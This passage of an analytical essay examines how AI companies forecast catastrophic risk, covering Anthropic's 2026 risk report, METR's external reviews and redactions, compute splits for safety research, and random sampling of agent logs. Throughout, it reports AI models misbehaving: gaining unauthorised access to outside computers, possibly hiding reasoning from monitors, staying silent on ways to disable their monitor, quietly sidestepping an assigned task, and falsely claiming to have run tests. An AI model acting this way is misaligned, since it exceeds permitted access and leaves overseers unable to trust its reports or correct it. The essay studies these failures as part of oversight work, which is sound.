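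Leaders can also overrule a warning without any bad intent, as happened at OpenAI in April 2025. The company released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, then withdrew it within days. It later explained that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the other tests and the reactions of a sample of users had looked good. The harm was small compared with those in the Preparedness Framework, but leaders would have the same difficulty weighing a vague worry against encouraging numbers for a more dangerous model.

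The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework still relies more on preset thresholds. The company defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards, and sets lower alert thresholds so that tests give early warning. When a model reaches a critical level, staff write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. An internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release and, for some dangers, before large-scale internal use.

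The February 2025 version named three councils within Google and Google DeepMind that might give such approval. Such a council both judges the forecast and gives permission, as Anthropic's two executives do. A council is harder for one person to dominate, but outsiders may find it harder to tell who was responsible for its decisions.

### The August 2026 risk report

The longest part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, hiding weaknesses in code or copying itself out of the company's control.

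The report divides the risk into known misalignment, hidden misalignment that would affect a model's behaviour in many situations, and hidden misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. For each kind, the risk is the chance that it exists, multiplied by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm that safeguards would not prevent. Anthropic makes eight claims about these quantities. For example, it considers hidden misalignment across many situations "very unlikely", partly because its tests would probably have found it.

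Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are bad at acting covertly, which means doing harm without revealing it in their written reasoning or their actions. Anthropic acknowledges that if this claim is wrong, several others fail too. Anthropic gives no numbers for this risk, so the ones here are invented. Suppose there is a 2% chance of hidden misalignment, a 10% chance that it would cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and a 20% chance that the safeguards would fail. The risk is then 0.04%. A model that was good at hiding could pass more tests and evade more safeguards, so the chance of hidden misalignment might rise to 10% and the chance that the safeguards fail to 80%, which makes the risk 0.8%. Even a 10% chance that the models can hide this well would raise the overall risk to about 0.12%, roughly three times the original figure.

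Anthropic has some reason to doubt its evidence about covert action. It found that it had accidentally graded some models partly on their written reasoning, in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. A model graded this way may learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning while still acting on them. Anthropic believes the grading made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring.

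Anthropic raised the overall rating from "very low" to "low" without a new calculation, and still thought that its arguments probably supported "very low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in which its models gained access to other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found these incidents only when it searched old records after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. As thezvi points out, this late discovery weakens the argument that Anthropic would have noticed if its models were behaving dangerously.

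The risk ratings are hard to interpret. In April 2026 Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", so the risk could rise without changing category. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the rating in the summary of its safety document on Mythos 5 from "low" to "very low", to match the main text. Seven weeks later "low" became the official rating. Readers could not have told from the evidence which word was the mistake, and thezvi would have been inclined to choose "medium".

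The list of eight pathways is also open to question. Anthropic claims that ruling out every pathway on it rules out most of the danger. But the company both wrote the list and chose the safeguards against each pathway. According to thezvi, the list would be convincing only if it worked like an exam whose questions Anthropic had not seen while preparing. The list also focuses on deliberate harm, whereas much of the damage in OpenAI's recent incidents was a side effect of agents pursuing other goals.

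Anthropic was more precise about new kinds of biological weapon. It estimated a 1% to 10% chance that a given well-resourced group would try to make one, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5% to 20% chance that the weapon would then be used or escape within a decade. If there are ten such groups, the total chance of a catastrophe per decade is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50, which matches the range thezvi reports from the document. The top of the range is 400 times the bottom, but a reader who thinks the chance of an accidental escape is too low, as thezvi does, can replace that figure and see how much the total changes.

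The report also revealed that earlier assessments had relied on a basic fact that was wrong. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors. About 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges with the models during that time. Anthropic retroactively changed its February rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Insiders, who are supposed to know their own systems best, did not know for eleven months that these filters were off. But nobody outside the company could have discovered the mistake, and Anthropic published it voluntarily.

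The report ends by weighing the benefits of Anthropic's work against the risks, and concludes that the company should continue developing AI. The benefits include supporting safety laws, setting an example for other companies and publishing information such as the report itself. Some of these benefits are real, but Anthropic cannot be objective about whether they are large enough. A company's estimate of how much good its existence does for the world is even harder to check than its forecast of its own risks, which can at least draw on test results.

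### Claude as a judge of its own danger

Anthropic also had Claude review the misalignment assessment, and included the result in the report. According to thezvi, Claude raised a concern that Anthropic had largely dismissed, that a company may shape a model to do well on its alignment tests without making it safer. Claude connected this with an accident in which Anthropic had repeatedly trained its models on transcripts of an AI pretending to be aligned, and also suggested that the company had completely removed at least one item from the public version. So the review was more than a formality, though these criticisms don't show that Claude would have mentioned a more damaging problem.

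A model has no bonus or shares, but it may have the same hidden flaws as the models it reviews. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* lists "motivated reasoning" among the alignment problems behind the cybersecurity incidents. A model that can rationalize a forbidden action might also rationalize a low estimate of risk.

Anthropic asked Mythos 5, Model 2 and earlier models to guess the most important weaknesses in the system that monitors them. None of them mentioned certain simple ways of disabling it. Their answers would look the same whether they didn't know about those weaknesses or knew and kept quiet. An allocator can at least ask what a human forecaster stands to gain.

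Models can also distort the evidence for a forecast while doing other work. When Anthropic asked Claude to invent new kinds of training data that would make a model misaligned, Claude improved existing methods but quietly avoided inventing new ones. Staff found this out three days later by reading its notes. Claude may have had good reasons to be uncomfortable with the task, but a researcher who saw only the results might have concluded that new methods were hard to find.

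People can test an AI assessor by checking whether it finds problems they already know about. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records. Simple filters selected 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those for unauthorised access to real systems. The search found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity.

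That is reassuring but not conclusive. A search that misses one incident in five would still find all four known ones about 41% of the time. Anthropic had also found the known incidents partly through earlier AI searches, so they may be the kind Claude is good at noticing. A stricter test would be to hide a few dozen realistic incidents, written by people or another company's model, among the records and count how many Claude found.

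The company also controls how it uses the model's opinion, so it could ask Claude for ten reviews and publish only the mildest. Publishing the instructions and every review would prevent this with little effort. An outside organisation could also put the same questions to another company's model. That model would be less likely to share Claude's blind spots, but its maker might benefit from a harsh review of a competitor.

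AI will probably do more risk assessment as it takes over more research. Anthropic's policy anticipates a time when AI systems do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and can also manipulate it. It recommends that developers at that stage apply very high standards of evidence and carefully consider whether AI systems have tampered with much of what the developers rely on.

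## Outside reviewers of company risk assessments

Some outside reviewers check whether a company's evidence supports its conclusion. Others choose for themselves which dangers to study and what evidence to collect, and only these independent assessments give the allocator a second forecast.

Suppose a company estimates a 0.4% risk of catastrophe from a new model, all of it from the model sabotaging safety research. A reviewer checks every step and finds no mistake. But the company never considered that the model might copy itself to outside computers, which adds another 1%. The reviewer approves the 0.4% estimate, although the true risk is about 1.4%. Careful reviewers also look for missing dangers, but the company's text still influences where they look. An independent assessment avoids this problem but takes more resources, because building an argument requires data and staff, while checking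 one mostly requires reading.

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR checked five of Anthropic's arguments and wrote two assessments of its own that covered the company.

### The first two reviews

The first review, in October 2025, examined Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, in which Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR read drafts with and without redactions and asked for more evidence, which Anthropic supplied in writing and in conversation. This exchange led to several revisions of both the report and the review. The revisions probably improved the report, but someone who reads only the final version learns little about the weaknesses that METR helped to remove.

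METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but disagreed with parts of the reasoning. It also warned that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review. All of METR's non-public evidence came from Anthropic, so METR could judge whether that evidence supported the conclusion but had little chance of discovering anything Anthropic had left out.

In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to an unredacted copy. It also used its own measurements of the length of software tasks the model could complete, so it no longer relied entirely on Anthropic's information. METR agreed that the risk was low and thought Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly. But it worried that the model might behave better when it recognised a test, and that some misbehaviour might have escaped detection. This time METR published separate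 reviews of the February 11 and March 3 versions and listed the differences between the two reviews.

### A survey with a missing answer

The May 2026 review was much more critical. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion.

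METR thought the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options, and poorly framed questions. Staff may also misjudge how much a model helps them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, 16 experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower.

METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument, which considered only whether a model could fully automate research. A model that greatly speeds up research could also contribute to a catastrophe by leaving less time to prepare for more dangerous models.

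Finally, one person had not answered one of the survey questions, and Anthropic's summary counted the missing answer as a no.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because Opus 4.6 had been in public use since February, METR had tested it, and nobody had publicly reported that it could automate a key field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Its agreement in May is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic had good grounds for its forecast in February. An executive who read only that METR agreed with the rating would have missed the more useful finding, that the company's method for producing the rating was unreliable.

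The missing answer probably made little difference by itself. Suppose a survey asks 20 researchers whether a model could replace a junior colleague, and 19 say no while one leaves the question blank. If those 19 are a random sample of staff, it is unlikely that more than about 15% of all staff would say yes. Counting the blank as a no lowers that limit only to about 14%. The small sample is a much bigger problem than the miscount. However, someone who believes the answer is yes might leave the question blank rather than say so.

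The miscount made the model look safer, as we would expect from motivated forecasting, but an honest mistake was equally likely to do so. Five independent mistakes in that direction would be more suspicious, because this would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. Even then, a reviewer checking a reassuring argument looks hardest for reasons it might be too reassuring, and so tends to find errors of that kind. A fair count would have to include mistakes in the other direction, such as the one in the safety document on Mythos 5, whose summary gave a higher rating than its main text.

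Deliberate deception seems unlikely, because Anthropic gave METR extra non-public material for the review. Carelessness is enough to explain the miscount. Anthropic's reliance on a weak survey looks more like motivated forecasting, which often involves accepting convenient evidence too easily. If the survey had suggested that Opus 4.6 could already automate research, Anthropic would probably have questioned the sample size before publishing. METR recommended a larger survey with finer answer options, and other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning.

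### An assessment of four companies

Also in May, METR published a forecast of its own, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw written reasoning. The companies also described how they used and monitored AI internally.

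METR organised the evidence around whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start rogue deployments. It concluded that they could plausibly start small ones but could not make them very hard to stop. It expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months. The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models broadly fits this warning, although METR had not predicted that event.

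The report assessed each company over a set period, February 16 to March 16, instead of waiting for a new model release. This matters because the companies' most capable models may spend months in internal use.

The companies had no right to approve the final text. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response. But each company could remove or anonymise its own non-public information, and could withdraw from the project without any public mention of it. Readers therefore cannot tell whether any company besides the four that stayed read METR's private report on its systems and then withdrew.

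METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected the report. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor very relevant, and it challenged redactions only when they seemed important. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. That would make the report less useful to an allocator, such as a regulator that has enough inspectors for only one company and needs to know which of the four poses the greatest risk.

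### The October review and Anthropic's veto

For the review that METR published on October 20, 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues saw only Anthropic's internal version of its August risk report. Anthropic used neither its veto nor its right to cut any part of the review. METR changed some wording after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions.

METR's best guess was that the risk from misalignment was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

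The shared rating makes this disagreement look less important than it is. If a model is safe because it is well aligned, its successor may be safe too, but if it is safe because it isn't capable enough to do much harm, the forecast needs to be redone for every stronger model.

### Evaluators inside the company

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in September to host embedded evaluators. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto, though Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive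 information.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company uses outside evaluators because it cannot publish all its information about safety. Some would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see that information and then share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risk. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has begun talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

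Anthropic wants evaluators to own no shares in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard for embedded evaluators, who work on the company's computers, in its offices, and only for as long as it gives them access. Financial independence may be a problem for Accenture, which announced a large business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025.

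Embedding evaluators in a company also doesn't guarantee that they can check whether it fixed the problems they found. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

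### What Anthropic removed in November

On November 5, METR published its most thorough study of a single company so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed Anthropic employees about 15 times and examined internal data on training methods, computing power and benchmark scores, as well as forecasts for a future model.

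METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that the figure falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

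Access to unreleased models made a difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue for a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate. The scores of internal models rule that out. (Mowshowitz is the blogger called thezvi.)

The published version omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's training methods are improving and details of what might slow progress down. METR listed these topics in a table and acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

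Anthropic therefore had less power over the November assessment than over the October review, but used it far more.

| | Frontier Risk Report, May | Misalignment review, October | Acceleration assessment, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could a company stop publication? | No, but it could withdraw early | Yes | No |
| What could it remove? | Its own non-public information | Anything | Any non-public information |
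| What did readers lose? | Some supporting detail | Nothing | Most of the most informative evidence |
| What did METR disclose about cuts? | Only those it considered highly relevant | That there were none | Which important topics were missing |

The difference probably arose because the October reviewers had seen one document, while the November team had seen some of Anthropic's most valuable commercial secrets. Deeper access gives a company more reason to redact, so the best-informed reviewer may be able to publish the smallest share of what they know.

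A veto over publication is still more dangerous than a right to redact, even if the company never uses it. A reviewer who knows that the company can block a review has a reason to soften it beforehand, and nobody outside sees a review that the company has blocked. A right to redact leaves the conclusion in print. In November the published conclusion was alarming, so Anthropic does not seem to have used its redactions to make itself look safer.

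Anthropic's stated reason for the cuts is hard to assess. Helping competitors move faster could make AI more dangerous, but it would also cost Anthropic money, so there are both safety and commercial reasons for the same redactions. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer cuts but accepts them as necessary to get the report, and he wants Congress to subpoena the full version. A less drastic solution would be for a second organisation, bound by the same confidentiality terms, to read the removed evidence and say whether it supports METR's conclusion.

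### Just below a factor of two

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models was low as of July 15. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This matters for outside review because, under Anthropic's policy, a plausible doubling of the pace of progress can help make such a review compulsory.

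*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of what Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called it "plausible" that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

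An estimate of 1.97 against a limit of 2 resembles the deficit forecasts that euro governments placed just under 3% of GDP. But a single number cannot establish a pattern, and Anthropic had given a reason to think the true figure was lower. The cause of the acceleration also matters. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, so if the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it by a factor of about 1.8. Anthropic's policy also requires that the change seem likely to lead to further acceleration. A reasonable person could therefore conclude that the models had not crossed the threshold, but readers of the public version could not tell how close the decision was.

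Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and read its November report, gave a less hesitant judgment than its formal review did. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Cotra compared the report with Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra could make that comparison because METR had published its estimates and Anthropic had published its definition. Readers could not have tested a bare verdict on whether the threshold had been crossed.

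This is the main argument for publishing evidence instead of verdicts. An allocator may also want to apply a different threshold. For example, a government that wanted to act once AI had made research 1.5 times as fast could use an estimate of 1.9, but it could not tell from "less than two" whether its threshold had been met.

However, more evidence would not always settle the matter. METR found that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Readers would still need expert help with such data. Including the central estimate and its range in the August report would have been easier, because they would have revealed very little about how Anthropic trains its models.

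### Whether METR can be a check on Anthropic

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues without qualification that METR is not a meaningful check on the company. METR and Anthropic have addressed some of the same concerns in their publications, more convincingly on some points than on others.

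METR accepts no money from AI companies for its evaluations, but it accepts free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. Gyges argues that these are worth millions of dollars and that an organisation that takes them is not independent. METR discloses on its website that companies give it tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. For the November assessment, it used them mostly to analyse Anthropic's data. Tokens used that way are a resource the client provides for the assessment, while tokens for METR's other research are closer to a fee. METR could make this difference clearer by publishing the market value of the tokens it receives and what it uses them for.

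Gyges also traces METR's funding to Anthropic's investors. METR recently received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving always meant the money for METR, but admits having no proof. This funding could bias METR towards either understating or overstating the risks, since donors who pay for research on AI's dangers may also want to hear about those dangers.

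The social ties are harder to dismiss. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from work on Anthropic. During the November assessment, one member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Disclosure helps readers, but it doesn't change what the team member hoped for while doing the work. In the experiments by Moore and colleagues, advisers favoured their clients even when they believed they were being neutral.

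METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands. Two and a half people worked for 11 weeks, or about half a year of one person's time. That was enough to answer one question about the pace of research but would not be enough to supervise the whole company. Six people are now embedded, and Anthropic is bringing in other evaluators, but Gyges is right that this is a small group for a company of its size.

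The most serious objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. A bank cannot legally dismiss its supervisors, but Anthropic would suffer only embarrassment. It can also narrow the work. During the November assessment, it dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and other research, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. The public promises made so far don't remove that pressure, and only a law or an enforceable contract could.

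METR's record does not settle the dispute. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating in all five reviews, but a captured reviewer and an honest one would both have done so if the risk was low each time. The criticism in the reviews is better evidence of independence, because a reviewer who mainly wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to call the company's evidence inadequate in May and again in October.

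METR's timing also limits how well it can act as a check, however independent it is, because a late review cannot stop a release that has already happened. METR published its November review almost four months after the date that the risk report covered. If Anthropic is improving its models at twice the earlier rate, they advanced as much in that time as they once did in nearly eight months.

### Making reviewers more independent

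*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, describes a more formal system. Auditors would verify a company's claims and also judge its practices against outside standards, so the company would not be the only one choosing the questions. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and work on standard terms, making it harder for a company to shop for a lenient one. People moving between AI companies and auditing firms would have to wait before starting the new job. Brundage and colleagues also want to explore ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the company under review.

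Some of these rules would have affected METR's work. Standard terms could have prevented Anthropic from holding a veto over one review and a redaction right over another two weeks later. A waiting period would have discouraged job talks during an assessment. But strict rules would exclude many of the people who understand the most advanced models, since most of them have worked for AI companies or know people who do. With so few qualified evaluators, it may make sense to start with disclosure and tighten the rules as more people train for the work.

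Independent auditors can still make mistakes, so the trial in Gujarat had other people repeat some of the auditors' measurements. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. METR's calculation from benchmark scores would be a good first one to repeat, because a second evaluator with the same data could redo it in much less time than the original assessment took. The second evaluator could also choose for itself which models and time periods to include, a choice that moved the answer from 1.1 to 2.9 in METR's analysis.

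## Dividing compute and human review

METR planned to check how Anthropic divides compute, but Anthropic dropped the check, so outsiders still know little about one of the main ways AI companies act on their risk forecasts.

A company can use its chips to run finished models for customers, to train and test stronger models (capability research), or to do research that makes models safer. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown in which capability research takes 66% of a company's compute. Real figures are rare. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research compute in one week of July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). If research took 70% of the company's total compute, safety work would take about 4% of it.

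The right split depends partly on how soon AI will have dangerous abilities. A company that expects weak models for years can put off some safety research, while one that expects AI to take over its research next year cannot. The split also depends on how much good an extra chip would do. Suppose moving 1,000 chips to safety research would cut the chance of a $10 billion catastrophe from 1% to 0.9%. That reduction is worth $10 million, so the company should move the chips if they would earn less than that elsewhere.

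An executive who wants to keep those chips could claim that the risk is only 0.4%, or could accept the 1% and claim that extra safety research would reduce it only to 0.98%, which would make the move worth just $2 million. The second claim sounds more candid, and outsiders would find it at least as hard to check.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI also warned that it had no way to stop such a system from going rogue, so it had published both an alarming forecast and a compute allocation that reflected it.

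*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen anonymous sources who said the team never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI reviewed compute budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra capacity between reviews. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had resigned. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a later New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at 1% to 2%.

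One source told Kahn that the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. Suppose the company had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023. The promise could have meant 20 units a year for four years, or 5 units a year, or very little until the fourth year. If the company's total compute doubled every year, the team's share at 5 units a year would shrink from 5% in the first year to about 0.6% in the fourth.

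Leaders who both interpret a promise and hand out the chips can claim for a long time that they are keeping it. A published definition and a log of refused requests would probably have let an outsider spot the problem within a few months. Instead, the team had to rely on the influence of Ilya Sutskever, one of its leaders. He lost that influence after voting in November 2023 to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Most of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting compute then got worse, though one said it had existed from the start.

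### Who should give up compute for safety

Extra compute for safety has to come from serving customers or from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this choice for a company that starts with 50% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. The company's total compute doubles every six months, and over 18 months its AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts.

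The danger at any moment is:

risk per month = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the monthly danger of having models of a given strength, and k is the danger from each further gain in strength. S is the knowledge that safety research has built up, and each increase of about 0.7 in S halves all later risk. Slower progress gives safety research more time before each new level of strength, but it leaves the world exposed to h for longer.

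Gan assumes that the speed of capability research rises with the square root of its compute, so halving its share of compute slows it by about 29%. Because total compute keeps growing, the company finishes only 4.1 months late.

A regulator in the model wants the lowest chance of catastrophe that keeps customers from losing services worth more than about two months of the average supply and delays no level of ability by more than a year. The table shows plans that take all the extra safety compute from customers and leave capability research at 50%.

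| Plan | Safety research | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| One fixed split | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | More than a third at first, falling to 5% | The rest | 51.0% |

Spending early works better because knowledge gained early reduces all later risk. Customers also lose less at that stage, when the company has fewer chips and weaker models.

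The 75% comes from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), and Gan does not present it as an estimate. If the risk starts at 25% instead, the twelve-stage plan lowers it to about 14%.

Whether customers alone should give up compute depends on what happens to the research chips after the 18 months. If those chips can then serve customers, every month of delay harms customers a lot, so taking compute from them now does less harm. If the chips can't serve customers, the company should slow capability research too. With a fixed split, reducing research's share to about 41% and leaving customers at 45% would lower the risk to 54.8%, and customers would lose the same amount as under the 57.7% plan.

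If capability research takes more than about 64% of compute, slowing research is also the better choice, whatever happens to the chips later. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, and concludes that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research. But that 73% includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the research share could be below 64%.

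Changing the starting risk from 75% to 25% doesn't change who should give up compute. That depends much more on how strongly extra compute speeds up capability research and how much safety researchers learn from extra compute. An independent forecaster could therefore help more by estimating those two quantities than by arguing over the total risk. The answer also depends on how much customers value the services they would lose, which is for the allocator to judge.

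### The accounts an outsider would need

Gan found that AI companies don't yet keep the accounts needed to audit such a plan, although the evidence comes only from Anthropic. In its IPO filing, Anthropic said it plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Its 6% estimate relied on best-effort labels for one week, and a large training run the following week could have made the share look much smaller.

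Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to report regularly how they use compute, and wants outside auditors to verify the reports. Dean and Larsen describe the records behind such a report, in which the company would log each job's chip-hours, chip type, user, model and purpose. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat.

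If the 6% error means 6% of all compute, an auditor could easily tell whether capability research takes 66% or 20%. But that error would be larger than the roughly 4% of compute that Anthropic may spend on safety, so the audit could not confirm a promise to raise that share to 8%.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as safety research. Training models on human ratings began partly as safety work, but it also made chatbots far more useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather label harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else. Gan's results support taking these labels seriously: across 13 versions of how safety research might work, not knowing whether it also advances capability could add up to 5.9 percentage points of risk. In Gan's main case, finding out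 whether it does would remove the added risk, while finding out whether safety research is weak would not reduce it.

An audit can confirm last quarter's split, but predicting what a different split would do also requires the company's plans for new chips and its records of how much past increases in compute sped up research. Early measurements of unreleased models would help too. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after that stage. But it doesn't reflect the second stage, in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so a forecaster who saw only the loss could miss a large improvement.

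An accounting firm could check the compute records, and METR or another group of embedded evaluators could make the forecast. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan for outside evaluators to monitor its compute figures. If the company carries out the plan, those evaluators could do the check that METR had to abandon.

### What a risk score leaves unread

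Companies record far more AI activity than people can read, so a risk score usually decides which records staff look at.

Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 sessions in a week, and its staff read the 200 with the highest scores. The agents misbehave in 300 sessions. In 40 of these they do obvious damage, such as deleting files, and all 40 get high scores. In the other 260 they claim to have run tests that they skipped, and those sessions get low scores. The staff find only the 40, so the company reports an incident rate of 0.4% when the true rate is 3%.

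The score looks excellent in the company's own records because every known bad session had a high score. If the company improves the score using only sessions that staff have read, the score will get better at detecting deleted files but not skipped tests. Deciding not to release a model hides outcomes in a similar way, but with sessions the company can easily fix the problem by having staff read some at random.

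### What fifty clean sessions show

Suppose the staff now choose 150 sessions by score, draw 50 at random from the remaining 9,850, and find that all 50 are clean. If 6% of the remaining sessions were bad, the chance of drawing 50 clean ones would be 0.94^50, or about 5%. The staff can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 6% of the remaining sessions are bad, but 6% would still be nearly 600 sessions.

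After n clean random reviews, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3/n.

| Clean random reviews | Highest plausible share of bad sessions |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing that the share is below 1% takes about 300 clean reviews. The staff can read 50 a week, so they would need six weeks, and the result would mean little if the company changed its agents during that time. The number of reviews needed hardly depends on the number of sessions, so 300 would also be enough for 10 million sessions.

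Even if the 150 high-scoring sessions were also clean, the company could validly divide 3 by 200 and claim a limit of 1.5% only if the score is at least as good as chance at picking out bad sessions. The random sample is supposed to test that assumption.

The rule also works only if readers recognise every bad session they review. If they notice only half, 50 clean reviews rule out only a share of bad sessions above about 12%. The company could measure how many they notice by mixing in some sessions that it knows are bad.

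Random reading is a poor way to find very rare events. Anthropic's search of 481 million records for unauthorised access found four serious incidents. If each were a single record, staff would have to read more than half the records at random to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. A company therefore needs to use the score to look for rare disasters and the random sample to learn what the score commonly misses.

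### Why reviewers stop looking

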